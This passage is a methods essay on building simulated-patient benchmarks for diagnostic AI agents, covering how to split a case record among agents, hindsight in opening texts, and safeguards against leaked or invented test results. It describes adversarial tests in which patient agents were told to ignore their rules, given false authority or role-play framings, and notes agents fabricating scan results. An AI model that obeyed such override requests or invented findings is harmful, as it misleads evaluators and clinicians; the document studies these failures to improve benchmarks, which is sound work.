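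Such results are common in some diseases and rare in others. In the audit of 933 conversations, Ferber and colleagues found 31 in which the patient agent mentioned earlier work-up. These included 14 of the 63 conversations about pancreatic cancer and 6 of the 135 about pulmonary embolism, while five of the eight diagnoses had none. The pattern was stronger with prompts designed to extract a diagnosis, when nine of ten patients with pancreatic cancer disclosed earlier work-up, compared with two of the 70 patients with other diseases. Ferber and colleagues counted these disclosures separately from leaks, which is right if the patient knew the results.

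Sometimes the earlier work-up had already established the diagnosis. Ferber and colleagues recorded this in a separate field for pancreatic cancer. Such a patient came to hospital for an operation or further treatment, so presenting her as undiagnosed would be misleading. Deleting her knowledge of the cancer would produce a patient who doesn't know why she has come. Her case is better left out of a diagnosis benchmark or used to test treatment decisions.

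### Medicines, treatment and images

Whether the patient agent should know about a medicine depends more on when the patient started it than on what it implies. If the invented patient had taken apixaban for years because of an irregular heartbeat, the patient agent should say so when asked, since a doctor would need to know. The same applies to other regular medicines that imply another illness, such as insulin. In her actual record, however, doctors started apixaban after the scan, so the patient agent should never be given that fact. If a home medicine gives away the diagnosis under test, someone had usually already made that diagnosis, so the designer should leave the medicine in place and reconsider the case.

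Any role that answers the doctor agent must exclude treatment that began after the diagnosis and signs of that treatment elsewhere in the record, such as an improvement on anticoagulants or an appointment at a clotting clinic. The grader needs these facts if the simulator also grades treatment, as MIRA does, but a moderator that judges only the diagnosis does not need them.

Medical images and their reports go to the measurement agent, although a patient could own a photograph of her rash. A radiology report may give the reason for the scan, compare it with earlier scans, describe what the images show (the findings) and end with the radiologist's conclusion. Chen and colleagues keep only the findings section, which leaves the doctor agent to interpret the description and removes any case facts given in the reason for the scan. This makes little difference for the invented patient, because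 the findings describe the clot.

### The invented case, sorted

The table applies these rules to the invented record. The weights are illustrative and follow ClinVerse's scale. Only facts that the doctor agent has to get from the patient have weights, and none of those facts is background.

| ID | Fact | When someone knew it | Assigned to | Set and weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Woman, aged 58 | Before the visit | Opening text and patient agent | *U*₀ | Anyone who meets her would know |
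| F2 | Breathless, with chest pain | Before the visit | Opening text and patient agent | *U*₀ | This is why she came |
| F3 | The pain comes when she breathes in | Before the visit | Patient agent | *U*, 2 | Only she can feel it |
| F4 | It started two days ago | Before the visit | Patient agent | *U*, 2 | She remembers when it began |
| F5 | A nine-hour flight | A week before the visit | Patient agent | *U*, 3 | She was on the flight, but may not connect it with her illness |
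| F6 | One calf looks swollen | Before the visit | Patient agent | *U*, 3 | She noticed it at home |
| F7 | Oxygen reading of 91% | Before the visit | Patient agent | *U*, 2 | She took the reading herself |
| F8 | Pulse of 112 | On examination | Measurement agent | *E* | Someone has to count it |
| F9 | 3 cm difference between the calves | On examination | Measurement agent | *E* | It takes a tape measure; linked to F6 |
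| F10 | D-dimer of 2,400 ng/mL | After the blood test | Measurement agent | *E* | It exists only if the doctor orders the test |
| F11 | CT angiography shows a clot | After the scan | Measurement agent | *E* | It exists only if the doctor orders the scan |
| F12 | Apixaban started | After the diagnosis | Deleted | None | It lies in the future and points to a clot |
| F13 | No echocardiogram | At the end of the stay | Measurement agent, marked as "not done" | None | No result exists, so the agent needs a rule for answering requests |
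| F14 | Pulmonary embolism | After the scan | Moderator | *y* | It is the answer |

The original record's single row for the complaint is now four facts, because the opening text gives only the main symptoms and the doctor agent has to ask about the rest. The examination row is now two facts. The form of a fact does little to identify its owner. For example, F7 and F8 are both numbers from simple measurements, but one comes from the patient's own device and the other from the examiner.

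The entry for the echocardiogram is easy to overlook because it contains no finding. If the designer leaves it out and the doctor agent orders the test, the measurement agent may invent a result.

### Removing too much

A cautious designer might give the patient agent no measurements or visible signs. This makes leaks easier to find, since any number in the patient's messages becomes suspicious. But it also removes facts that a real patient would report, and it can distort the score.

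Suppose two doctor agents question the invented patient. The first asks when the trouble started and whether she has travelled. The second asks the same questions and also asks about her legs. Facts F3 to F7 have a total weight of 12. The first agent collects 5 points and scores 42%, and the second collects 8 and scores 67%.

Suppose the designer takes the swollen calf and the oximeter reading away from the patient agent. The total falls to 7, and both doctor agents score 5 out of 7, or 71%. Both scores rise even though the patient agent has less information, and the second doctor agent gets no credit for its better question. If the patient agent treats every missing symptom as absent, as MIRA's does, it will also tell the second doctor agent that the patient's legs are normal. This false answer makes a clot seem less likely, so asking the better question may leave the second doctor agent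 worse off.

The sorted record makes such a blanket ban unnecessary, because a self-check can compare the patient agent's draft with the list of facts that agent may hold. The check would allow "my oximeter said 91" and block "my D-dimer was 2,400", which a search for numbers could not tell apart.

Deleting later events can also leave too little evidence to reach the recorded diagnosis. Ferber and colleagues removed a very small number of MIRA cases because core evidence was missing, for example when a patient had been scanned at another hospital before transfer and the images weren't in the record. In the published reviews, a referee raised the concern that the reference answer for the remaining cases, the diagnosis at discharge, may depend on information that did not exist in the emergency department. The referee suggested asking a panel of emergency physicians to diagnose some cases from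 the initial data alone.

An easier first check is to give a strong model every fact that remains and see whether it reaches the recorded diagnosis. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-5.6 Sol on ClinVerse cases, and it named the right three-character ICD-10 category in 45.8% of them. A designer can use the failures to decide which cases a physician should read first, but they don't show that more than half of the cases are unsolvable, because the model may have reasoned badly or chosen a neighbouring code. In one interactive run on a case recorded as sepsis, the doctor agent obtained every abnormal laboratory and microbiology result and still diagnosed a bile duct disease. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the available findings may not have been enough to establish the recorded diagnosis.

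## Writing the opening text without hindsight

The doctor agent reads the opening text before it deals with any role, so the role split does nothing to restrict what that text reveals. The invented patient could have either of these openings:

> A 58-year-old woman with breathlessness and chest pain.

> A 58-year-old woman has had breathlessness and pleuritic chest pain for two days. She took a nine-hour flight a week ago and has noticed a swollen calf.

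The second opening reveals most of what a good history would uncover, even though it names no disease, includes no test result, and contains only what the patient could have reported. The doctor agent was supposed to ask for five facts with a total weight of 12, and this opening supplies four of them, with a combined weight of 10. Only the oximeter reading is left, so under ClinVerse's rules the history-taking score would be 1 if the doctor agent asks about that reading and 0 if it doesn't.

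Designers end up with openings like the second because they usually write them from a discharge summary or a published case report. Whoever wrote that document knew the patient had a clot, so had a reason to mention the flight and the calf and to leave out whatever turned out not to matter.

### An opening with examination findings in it

Openings can also contain facts that no patient could report. Chen and colleagues print one ClinVerse consultation turn by turn, with the patient whose home blood pressure sometimes reached 190–210. Before the doctor agent asks anything, the controller tells it about the patient's long-term illnesses and smoking, then the admission examination, which found a left cervical bruit, slight weakness and clumsiness on the right side, and an unsteady gait.

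A bruit is a whooshing sound that a doctor hears through a stethoscope over a narrowed artery. A bruit on the left of the neck suggests a narrowed left carotid artery, which supplies the side of the brain that controls the right side of the body. The recorded diagnosis was a stroke with a blocked or narrowed carotid artery, so the opening comes close to describing that diagnosis. The doctor agent ordered a neurological examination on its fourth turn, and the laboratory physician repeated the bruit and the unsteady gait and added some new findings.

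ClinVerse separates examination findings from the patient's facts, which should have prevented this. Its filter for text that reveals the diagnosis didn't catch it either, probably because a bruit is a sign rather than a disease. The doctor agent later diagnosed a stroke without mentioning the carotid artery and received full marks on both diagnosis scores. It had also seen an MRI scan by then, so the transcript can't show whether the early findings changed the result. A single consultation also can't show how common such openings are.

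A designer can catch this kind of error by tracing each statement in the opening text to a fact in the sorted record and rejecting any statement whose fact belongs to the measurement agent. The second opening for the invented patient would still pass this check, because all its facts belong to the patient agent.

### Four versions of the same case

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much the choice of text matters. Their audit, HindAudit, uses emergency and urgent admissions from MIMIC-IV, excluding injuries, mental disorders, transfers and cases in which the diagnosis seemed to be known before admission. They then kept one admission per patient from the 50 most common diagnosis groups, with at most 600 per group, leaving 27,489 admissions. They used most of these to train statistical models. The main comparison of texts used 1,053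 test cases, each with a record from triage, the quick assessment on arrival that decides how urgently a patient needs care.

Zhu and colleagues prepared four versions of each case. For one of them, the benchmark-style summary, they reused the instruction from DiagGym, a simulator that Qiu and colleagues built from MIMIC-IV in 2025. The instruction to the language model is to summarize only what was known before the patient reached hospital, without tests or treatments, and it includes the sentence "Do not mention or imply any diagnostic conclusions". A second DiagGym prompt screens out summaries that name the diagnosis.

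Four language models then read one version at a time and ranked the 50 diagnosis groups. Guessing would put the right group first 2% of the time. In a separate experiment, six interactive agents could order tests before answering.

| Version of the case | Contents | Four models, no tests | Six agents, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | no figure |
| Presentation-time reconstruction | Sex, triage record, allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% | 30.7% |
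| Benchmark-style summary | A model's summary of the patient's state before arrival | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| Discharge history | The discharge summary up to the physical examination | 45.3% | 43.2% |

Without tests, the models scored 14.2 points higher with the summary than with the reconstruction, and 19.8 points higher with the discharge history. A fifth model, from another family, showed slightly larger gaps. When Zhu and colleagues used the same model and instruction to rewrite the reconstruction as a narrative, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, so the summary's advantage doesn't come from being a readable story.

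The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. With a reworded prompt, one model's gap fell from 14.9 to 10.0 points for the summary and from 20.7 to 7.1 for the discharge history. The comparison used only open models small enough to run on a local server, and nobody has repeated it with a frontier model.

### Which results were planned

Zhu and colleagues registered seven tests, writing down the hypothesis, the measure and the rule for success before each run. Five concerned simulated laboratory results, where they expected hindsight to enter, and none met its rule. The sixth compared the summary with the chief complaint by measuring how much probability two text classifiers gave to the right diagnosis. It also failed, and one classifier was much less confident than the other. The classifiers were 13.4 points more accurate with the summary than with the chief complaint, but Zhu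 and colleagues kept to their rule and reported the test as not supported.

The comparison of the four versions came after these failures and was exploratory. Anyone who makes enough comparisons will eventually find a large difference, so Zhu and colleagues registered a seventh test to repeat this one on 1,091 cases from patients whose records no language model had yet read in the study. The gaps for the summary and the discharge history both had to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide. They were 11.1 and 18.1 points, respectively.

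This makes a chance finding unlikely. But the new patients came from the same hospital and selection process. Zhu and colleagues also kept the registrations in their own timestamped protocol and designed each test after seeing the previous result. They don't claim that the replication is an independent confirmation.

### Why removing the diagnosis doesn't fix the text

The usual safeguard is to filter for the disease's name. DiagGym's filter checks whether the summary directly contains it. The filter in *VeriDx* (2026) uses a model to check whether the opening directly states the confirmed diagnosis and, if so, cuts the phrase. Both stop a doctor agent from copying the answer. In HindAudit, DiagGym's filter rejected 34.6% of the summaries, so the problem is real. A small local model wrote and filtered these summaries, and a stronger one might state the diagnosis less often.

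Of the summaries that passed, 46.9% still contained a diagnosis word. Zhu and colleagues therefore deleted diagnosis terms from all four versions and ran the models again. Accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points on each version, but the gaps stayed at 14.8 and 20.3 points. They also tried deleting words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and past history from the summaries. With all of these and the diagnosis terms removed, a text classifier that only counts words and phrases still put 49.9% of cases in the right group, compared with 35.8% when it used the chief complaint.

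The words that the classifier relied on most help explain this. They included "melena" (black, tarry stools) for bleeding in the gut, "pleuritic", "clots" and "pe" for pulmonary embolism, and "calf" and "swelling" for clots in the veins. A longer list of names would catch "pe", but no sensible filter could remove "calf", because some patients do report a swollen calf.

A filter also can't detect that somebody selected the symptoms. Each statement in the second opening is true and harmless by itself, but together, with nothing irrelevant around them, they hint at the diagnosis. A doctor writing the invented patient's note on her arrival, with pneumonia in mind, might have recorded cough, fever and sick relatives and never mentioned the flight.

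The summary helped most with conditions that doctors usually confirm by a scan or procedure, adding 48 points for intestinal obstruction and 34 for stroke caused by a blocked artery. It didn't help with nausea, headache or non-specific chest pain, where the complaint is already close to the diagnosis. Each group had 10 to 31 cases, so the individual values are rough.

In rare diseases, treatment may be the stronger clue. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues, *Auditing Evaluation Artifacts and Data Leakage in Large Language Model Systems for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, which showed that language models infer diagnoses from treatments mentioned in case narratives written afterwards. Some drugs are prescribed almost only for one rare disease, so naming the drug effectively reveals the diagnosis. In HindAudit, deleting treatment words changed the classifier's accuracy by less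 than a point. The two findings are compatible because HindAudit covers common emergencies and its summaries were supposed to leave out hospital treatment.

### How much of the gap is hindsight

Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on hindsight. MIMIC-IV contains no notes that emergency physicians wrote at the bedside, so the reconstruction lacks the account of how the illness developed that a real doctor would have. The invented patient may have volunteered the flight and the calf within her first minute in the emergency department, or they may have come up only after the scan, when somebody went back to ask about risk factors. A summary that mentions them benefits from hindsight only in the second case, but the finished text looks the same in both.

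The reconstruction also understates, in smaller ways, what was available on arrival. It has no list of current medicines, its triage complaint is terser than the complaint in the discharge summary, and MIMIC's de-identification removes the social history. However, the past illnesses and family history come from the discharge summary, so they may contain some hindsight, which would make the gap look smaller. This effect is probably small, because the whole reconstruction scored only 0.2 points above the chief complaint.

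Part of the discharge history's advantage must come from hindsight. Between 42% and 47% of these histories list a procedure, and a doctor meeting the patient could not have known about a procedure done later in the same stay.

The distinction matters less for an interactive simulator than for a written test. Even if the whole gap came from facts that a doctor could have obtained at the bedside, the doctor agent would still have received them without asking, and a large part of the simulator's purpose is to find out whether it asks.

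### What happens when the doctor agent can order tests

Zhu and colleagues found that all six agents they tested did better with richer opening texts, even when the agents could request further findings. The agents could ask for up to eight items, including blood panels, the first scan and the admission examination, and received the real results from the record. On average, they gained 7.2 points from the summary and 12.5 from the discharge history.

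Four of these agents ran on the models from the first experiment, which allows a rough comparison on the same cases. They averaged 25.4% without tests and 30.8% with tests when they started from the reconstruction, and 39.7% without tests and 38.3% with tests when they started from the summary. The prompts differed, so the small drop may mean nothing, but there is no sign that testing helped once the agents had read the summary. A benchmark that opens with such a summary may therefore be a poor measure of how well a doctor agent investigates, which is a more serious fault than an inflated score.

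The ranking of the agents was much more stable. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting the pairs that appear in the same order in both, subtracting the pairs that appear in opposite orders and dividing by the total number of pairs. Six agents form 15 pairs. Between the summary and the reconstruction, 14 pairs kept their order and one reversed, so tau is

(14 − 1) ÷ 15 = 0.87.

The pair that reversed was Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B. Phi-4 was 2.6 points ahead when both started from the reconstruction and 0.7 points behind when both started from the summary, differences small enough to be noise. However, the agents tested were far apart in ability, scoring from 22.5% to 38.7% on the reconstruction. Starting from the summary raised scores by 4.9 to 8.6 points depending on the agent, and that variation could reorder closely matched models. A leaderboard built on summaries can probably separate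 strong models from weak ones, but its percentages shouldn't be read as accuracy in clinical practice.

### Choosing a source for the opening text

The safest opening for a simulator built on hospital records uses only triage data: age, sex, the chief complaint and perhaps the vital signs. Staff record these before anyone has made the diagnosis. Vital signs seem to reveal little about the diagnosis, since the reconstruction's score was close to the chief complaint's. The main drawback is that only about 60% of the admissions in HindAudit had a triage record.

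The rest of the history then goes to the patient agent, and the doctor agent has to ask for it. Some hindsight remains because the patient agent's facts still come from the discharge summary. If the patient agent recites them all in reply to "What brings you in?", the doctor agent will have the same information after one turn as the second opening would have given it.

A dated cut-off allows a fuller opening. The designer picks a moment, such as the end of the first assessment, and uses only text written by then. This excludes a discharge summary, even one that describes the patient's calf as it was on the first morning, because its author decided several days later to mention the calf. A note from that morning may also lean toward a diagnosis, but only one that the doctor suspected at the time.

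This method needs a hospital that keeps its early notes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used only admission records from a single hospital, so a diagnostic evaluation can work without discharge summaries. It used them for the practical reason that outpatient notes in large Chinese hospitals tend to be too brief. Admission records can still contain hindsight. If the invented patient had her scan in the emergency department before a ward doctor admitted her, the admission note would probably begin with the clot.

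If the doctor agent can search reference material, the cut-off has to cover that material too. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) examined programs that rank rare diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with a curated database. Some database entries came from the published report about the patient being tested. When the researchers removed those entries and left the patient's case unchanged, accuracy fell sharply.

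Designers who work from published case reports can use neither method, because the reports come with no triage record or dated notes. They can keep their opening text and report a presentation-time baseline beside the score, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. For case reports, this could mean running the same doctor agents from an opening cut down to age, sex and main complaint. A reader who sees 37.9% next to 30.7% can tell how much of the score depends on the opening, although any hindsight in the opening remains.

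Having the doctor agent diagnose each case from the full opening text, without asking questions or ordering tests, is also a useful check and takes one model call per case. If the score is close to the interactive score, as it was with the summaries in HindAudit, the opening text needs rewriting before anyone spends more time on the roles.

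## Building a patient agent that cannot reveal test results

When the opening text is short, the doctor agent has to get most of the history from the patient agent. It can also ask questions that no patient could answer, such as "What did your scan show?" before anyone has ordered a scan. The table shows four possible outcomes of asking that question.

| Answer | Does the patient agent hold the CT report? | Kind of answer |
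|---|---|---|
| "I haven't had a scan. I've only just got here." | Either | Good: the doctor agent still has to order the scan |
| "They found a clot in my lung." | Yes | A leak |
| "They said it was pneumonia." | No | A fabricated finding that misleads |
| "They found a clot in my lung." | No | A fabricated finding that happens to be right |

The same sentence appears twice because the words alone don't show whether the patient agent disclosed a result or made one up. To tell which happened, a reviewer also has to know what case information the agent had. The two problems need different fixes, since taking the CT report away from the patient agent stops it from disclosing the result but not from inventing one.

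Whether a result is leaked or fabricated also affects the score, because a leaked result is always the real one and a fabricated result is right only if the model guesses correctly. The invented patient's flight, swollen calf and breathlessness make a clot easy to guess. The guess adds no information to her history, but a doctor agent that mistakes it for a scan report may stop investigating.

Reviewers should therefore count the two errors separately. *VeriSim* (2026), a framework that tests medical AI on patients who communicate poorly, has a rating form that nearly does this. Raters use one item to record whether the patient mentioned a symptom that is not in the record, and another to record whether it revealed the diagnosis or information that only a physician would have. The first item does not cover invented test results, such as a scan, so a designer who borrows the form should add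 an item for them.

The three main safeguards are telling the patient agent not to disclose test results, keeping the results away from it, and checking each answer before the doctor agent sees it.

### Telling the patient agent not to disclose

An instruction is the easiest safeguard to add because nobody has to sort the record first. MIRA relies on one to hide later events in the patient's history summary, and gives text beginning "in the ED" as an example of what to withhold. The rest of the prompt, which Ferber and colleagues print in full, also limits what the patient agent says. The agent should answer closed questions without adding anything, answer open questions in one to three sentences, and say it doesn't know a drug's dose if the summary doesn't give one.

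This approach is weak because the model has to work out which facts the instruction covers. "In the ED, D-dimer 2,400" is easy to recognise as a later event. If the summary only lists "D-dimer 2,400", the model has to infer that somebody measured it after the patient arrived. A doctor agent's question can also make a forbidden fact seem relevant, and the model can use that fact because it is in the prompt.

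A narrower rule leaves less to the model's judgement. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), one simulator plays the patient and also releases test reports. It releases a report only when the audiologist requests that test by name through a dedicated tool call, which is a structured message that a program can recognise. It may release at most one report per turn and none on the first turn. A conversational question such as "What did your scan show?" should never produce a report. If the reports are in the simulator's prompt from the start, this rule is still an instruction that the model might break. If a program instead adds each report after the tool call, the simulator has no report to disclose before then.

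How well a simulator follows its instructions also depends on the underlying model. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another single simulator with rules about what to release, and its designers chose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct because that model followed instructions reliably.

### Keeping the results away from it

A patient agent can't disclose a report it never receives, but it can still disclose any findings the designer leaves in its case information. *CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital, gives its patient agent the medical history and physical examination findings but no laboratory results or final diagnosis. In the invented case, a patient agent given the same kinds of information could not reveal the D-dimer, but it could report a 3 cm difference between her calves before anyone had measured them.

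A patient history taken from a doctor's note can still contain test results. Even if the results are withheld, the model may invent them. A question about a scan presupposes that one took place, and a language model with no information about one may go along with the premise.

A simple remedy is to give the patient agent something true to say by including a sentence in its prompt, which could be "You have just arrived, and nobody has tested you during this visit." The sentence should be the same in every case so that it doesn't reveal which results the record contains. If the patient has earlier test results, the prompt should also include what the patient already knows about them.

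The patient agent's knowledge should also change during the consultation. In MIRA, the patient agent learns from its prompt that the doctor will report test results as they arrive. Once the doctor agent has told the invented patient about the clot, she can talk about it, and a reviewer should not count this as a leak.

### Checking each draft

A self-check adds a step between the patient agent and the doctor agent:

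1. The patient agent drafts an answer.
2. A checker compares each statement in the draft with the facts that the patient may know and with what the doctor agent has already told her.
3. If every statement has support, the controller sends the answer and logs the facts it revealed.
4. If a statement has no support, the checker rejects the draft or removes the statement.

Checking the patient agent's replies against the patient's own facts can stop both leaks and fabricated findings, because those facts support neither. If the agent says a scan showed a clot, the checker can reject the claim because the patient's facts include no scan result, even if the claim is true.

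ClinVerse's self-check also compares the draft with the underlying case evidence. This can catch contradictions that the patient's facts alone would not reveal. Used by itself, however, it can leak a test result even if the patient agent never had the report, because blocking false guesses makes the true one more common. Suppose a patient agent without the CT report drafts "The scan showed a clot" in 30% of attempts, "The scan was clear" in 30% and "I haven't had a scan" in 40%. If the scan did show a clot, a checker with access to the real result that blocks only false results would remove "The scan was clear". If the patient agent then drafts again until an answer passes, it will report a clot in 30 ÷ 70, or 43%, of runs. In a case with a clear scan, it would never report a clot.

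Comparing the draft with the patient's own facts first avoids this, because every guess about the scan then fails, whether right or wrong. A checker that holds the full record should not rewrite answers freely, since it could add a hidden fact while correcting a sentence. The checker is safer if it rejects the draft, asks for another, and uses a fixed reply such as "I'm not sure" if the second draft also fails.

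*ProMed* (2025), a method for training medical models to ask useful questions, has a patient simulator that answers from the complete set of facts. One version adds a fact checker, which mainly guards against invented facts rather than leaks, because the patient is allowed to disclose all the real facts.

### ClinVerse's stress test

Chen and colleagues tested the split and the self-check separately and together. For each of 100 cases, they asked the simulated patient six improper questions, which requested the diagnosis, examination results or the complete medical record. They used the same cases and questions in all four settings, giving 600 answers per setting. In the settings without the split, a single patient agent held the whole record. The settings they call "neutral" had no self-check.

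| Setting | Any suspected disclosure | Disclosure on test-related questions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patient, neutral | 47.2% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
| Split, neutral | 36.8% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| Single patient, self-check | 25.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Split and self-check | 5.7% | 13.5% | 84.7% |

On test-related questions, each safeguard alone lowered disclosure by about 20 points, and the two together lowered it by 73.5. This is a much larger effect than two independent safeguards would have. If each had removed the same share of disclosures with or without the other, the rate with both would have been

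87.0% × (66.0 ÷ 87.0) × (67.0 ÷ 87.0) = 50.8%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that access control and answer checking address different sources of leakage and that both are necessary. The split may also make the self-check work better. When a single patient holds the whole record, a checker may accept a real CT result because it is in that record. After the split, nothing in the patient's facts supports the same statement, so the checker has a clear reason to block it.

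The self-check seems to have helped more with questions that weren't about tests. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of test-related questions, but two per case would fit the published percentages. If so, and if the overall figure includes every test-related disclosure, the disclosure rates for the other 400 answers in each setting were about 27% with neither safeguard, 22% with the split alone, 5% with the self-check alone and 2% with both. A checker can probably recognise a named diagnosis more easily than decide whether a patient might know a test result.

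Chen and colleagues calculated the refusal and disclosure rates independently, so the two need not add up to 100%. An answer such as "I can't give you the report, but it was a clot" could count in both. With the split alone, the rates add up to 56.5%, so at least 43.5% of the answers contained neither a disclosure nor a refusal. In those answers, the patient might have described her symptoms again.

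### Why a patient without the results still "discloses"

The split patient should hold no unrevealed results, yet its disclosure rate was 66.0%. Part of that rate is explained by how Chen and colleagues labelled the answers. A program searched the text for suspicious words, and no clinician judged the matches. The label "disclosure" also covered objective findings that the case did not support, so invented scan results counted as well as real ones.

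Many of these disclosures are therefore likely fabrications. A patient agent asked about its blood tests may invent a plausible value, and the program would flag the answer whether or not the value matched the record. If so, the self-check lowered the rate largely by blocking invented values.

Some real results may also have remained in the patient's history. ClinVerse extracts the patient's facts partly from the history of present illness, and it does not always separate out examination findings. For example, the opening text of its printed consultation includes a neck bruit.

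Other flagged answers may have been harmless. A word search could flag a patient's home blood pressure reading as a hospital measurement. Depending on its word list, it could also flag "I don't know whether the CT showed a clot".

The published rates cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They also do not give a firm upper limit on real leaks, because a word search may miss a result stated in plain language, such as "something is blocking the blood in my lung". To tell the possibilities apart, a reviewer would have to compare each flagged answer with the full record and with the part given to the patient agent. An exact match on a D-dimer of 2,400 would almost certainly be a leak, while "a clot" could still be a guess.

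The experiment also varies who holds the record and whether a checker reads the draft, but it has no separate condition in which the prompt firmly forbids disclosure, so it doesn't measure how much a strict instruction would help. The 87.0% rate for the single patient agent shows that giving one model the whole record is risky without further protection, but not that a well-written prompt would fail as often.

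### What MIRA's audits measured

Ferber and colleagues report far better results for a patient agent that relies on instructions. They audited 933 conversations, covering the same 311 patients with three kinds of doctor: MIRA, board-certified physicians and a group of mixed seniority. They found no leaks, and the upper confidence limit for the leak rate was 0.4%. They counted a leak if the agent revealed the diagnosis, or another diagnostic conclusion in the history that the patient could not have known on arrival.

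They then tried to make the patient agent disclose a diagnosis. They tested 11 requests on ten cases of each of the eight diseases, which produced 880 answers. In some requests, they asked directly for a list of possible diagnoses or told the patient agent to ignore its rules. In others, they claimed authority over it, gave a legal reason for disclosure, or presented the request as role play or verse. None of the answers contained a leak.

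However, all 11 requests concerned diagnoses or suspicions, and none specifically asked for a laboratory value or a scan result. ClinVerse's disclosure rate was highest on questions about tests, so MIRA's adversarial results provide little evidence on the question at the start of this section. The two studies also labelled answers differently and gave their patients different material. MIRA's patient agent had a history summary and a medication list, while ClinVerse's single patient had the full record. The contrast between 0% and 87.0% is therefore not evidence that instructions work better than a split.

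*ClinDEF* (2025), another simulator with separate patient and examiner agents, has the same problem of definition. Five clinicians reviewed 200 of its cases and judged that 99.0% had no leak, but they counted a leak only if the patient or examiner directly disclosed the diagnosis before the doctor agent reached it. A case in which the patient recited her D-dimer and CT findings without naming pulmonary embolism could have passed.

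MIRA's adversarial tests show that what a patient agent discloses depends closely on the information it has. The 11 patients who mentioned tests from before the emergency visit did so in 119 of their 121 answers, almost regardless of how the request was worded. Patients with no earlier tests to report never mentioned any.

These 119 answers are 13.5% of the 880. A word search might have flagged most of them as disclosures, but the manual review accepted them all because the patients could have known about the tests.

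Ferber and colleagues also checked whether the patient agent gave stable answers. They sampled 622 questions from conversations with MIRA and the physicians, had a language model rephrase each one, and compared the answers with each other and with the documented history. A physician and a language-model judge rated the answers separately.

| Comparison | Consistent, according to the physician | Consistent, according to the model judge |
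|---|---|---|
| Original answer and answer to the rephrased question | 618 of 622 (99.4%) | 615 of 622 (98.9%) |
| Original answer and documented history | 583 of 587 (99.3%) | 576 of 585 (98.5%) |
| Answer to the rephrased question and documented history | 583 of 588 (99.1%) | 574 of 587 (97.8%) |

The comparisons with the history have smaller totals because they exclude answers with no medical content, such as "Thank you". The results suggest that the patient agent rarely contradicted itself or its record in ordinary conversation, so two doctors who ask for the same fact in different words should get compatible answers.

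High consistency does not rule out leaks. If the invented patient replied "They found a clot in my lung" to both versions of a question, the answers would match each other and the record. A consistency check is better at finding fabricated results, though it can miss some of those too. Under the model judge's instructions, an answer is consistent even if it leaves out details from the history or denies a symptom that the history doesn't mention. A patient agent could therefore pass while withholding useful facts or wrongly denying a symptom that the designer left out of its summary.

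### What the safeguards cost

A patient agent that refuses most improper questions might also refuse proper ones. Chen and colleagues checked for this in 98 ordinary consultations, in which the doctor agent, Qwen3-32B, asked the patient 393 questions, or about four per consultation. Only a small fraction of the answers matched their list of refusal phrases, and most of those expressed normal uncertainty about symptoms, history or medicines. In two cases, the doctor agent asked for a diagnosis or result that the patient could not supply, and the patient referred it to the laboratory physician.

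This is reassuring about open refusals, but a patient agent can also withhold a fact without refusing. If the self-check removes "my oximeter said 91" from a longer answer, the doctor agent receives an ordinary reply and has no reason to ask again. A search for refusal phrases would miss the omission. Qwen3-32B also asked few questions and collected only 14.0% of the patient's undisclosed information, weighted by importance, so these consultations did not test the patient agent very hard.

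Low collection rates are difficult to interpret for the same reason. The best doctor agent in ClinVerse's main comparison, GPT-5.6-Luna, had a collection rate of 35.6%. Much of the shortfall probably comes from questions that the doctor agents never asked, but some could come from the self-check blocking permitted facts. The simulated patients also have different personalities, which affect how readily they share information. Running the same consultations with and without the self-check would help isolate its effect. A designer can also log the rejected drafts and have someone read a sample to look for home readings, earlier diagnoses and old test results that the patient was allowed to mention.

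Brief answers can be realistic, because real patients don't recite their whole history at once. Ferber and colleagues studied when their patient agent disclosed information during 80 conversations with MIRA. A physician and a language model labelled 1,344 patient statements by whether they helped establish the diagnosis, and for every disease fewer than half did. In appendicitis, all the relevant statements had appeared by the middle of the conversation, while in pulmonary embolism they kept appearing until the end. A doctor agent that stops asking early would therefore miss more in the embolism cases, which is fair if the patient agent would have answered further questions.

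It is uncertain how much a patient's manner affects diagnosis. Ferber and colleagues changed the patient agent in six ways, such as making her anxious, convinced that she was healthy, or able to speak only French. Across 80 cases per change, MIRA's accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10.0 points. None of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but 80 cases could be too few to detect a moderate effect.

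Safeguards against leaked results do not stop a patient agent from talking like a doctor. Its facts usually come from medical notes, so it may use clinical terms, much as SDBench's gatekeeper does. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the standard reply for a symptom missing from the record is "The patient denies this symptom", which is how a doctor would write it in a note. Such wording reveals no test result, but it does part of the doctor agent's work by translating a complaint into a clinical term.

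MIRA's prompt instructs the patient agent to speak in simple terms without medical jargon and still provide all the information it has. Those aims can conflict when a technical word has no short equivalent. Writing the patient's facts in everyday language when sorting the record helps, so that the invented patient's prompt contains "it hurts when I breathe in" instead of "pleuritic". The original wording can stay in a separate field for reviewers. The self-check then has to compare meanings, because a patient who says "it catches me when I take a deep breath" has reported the same fact.

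## Returning test results, including for tests never done

When the patient agent has no test results to disclose, the doctor agent has to order them from the measurement agent. Some orders for the invented patient, such as a D-dimer, are easy to answer. An order for "blood tests" is harder because it doesn't name a test, and an order for an echocardiogram is harder still because nobody did one.

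### How specific an order must be

In SDBench, Nori and colleagues require the doctor agent to order specific tests, such as a "CBC" (complete blood count) rather than "blood work". Their gatekeeper also withholds any finding that proves a disease on its own until the doctor agent orders the exact test that shows it. Without such rules, a request for "blood work" would return the invented patient's D-dimer result even if the doctor agent had never considered a clot.

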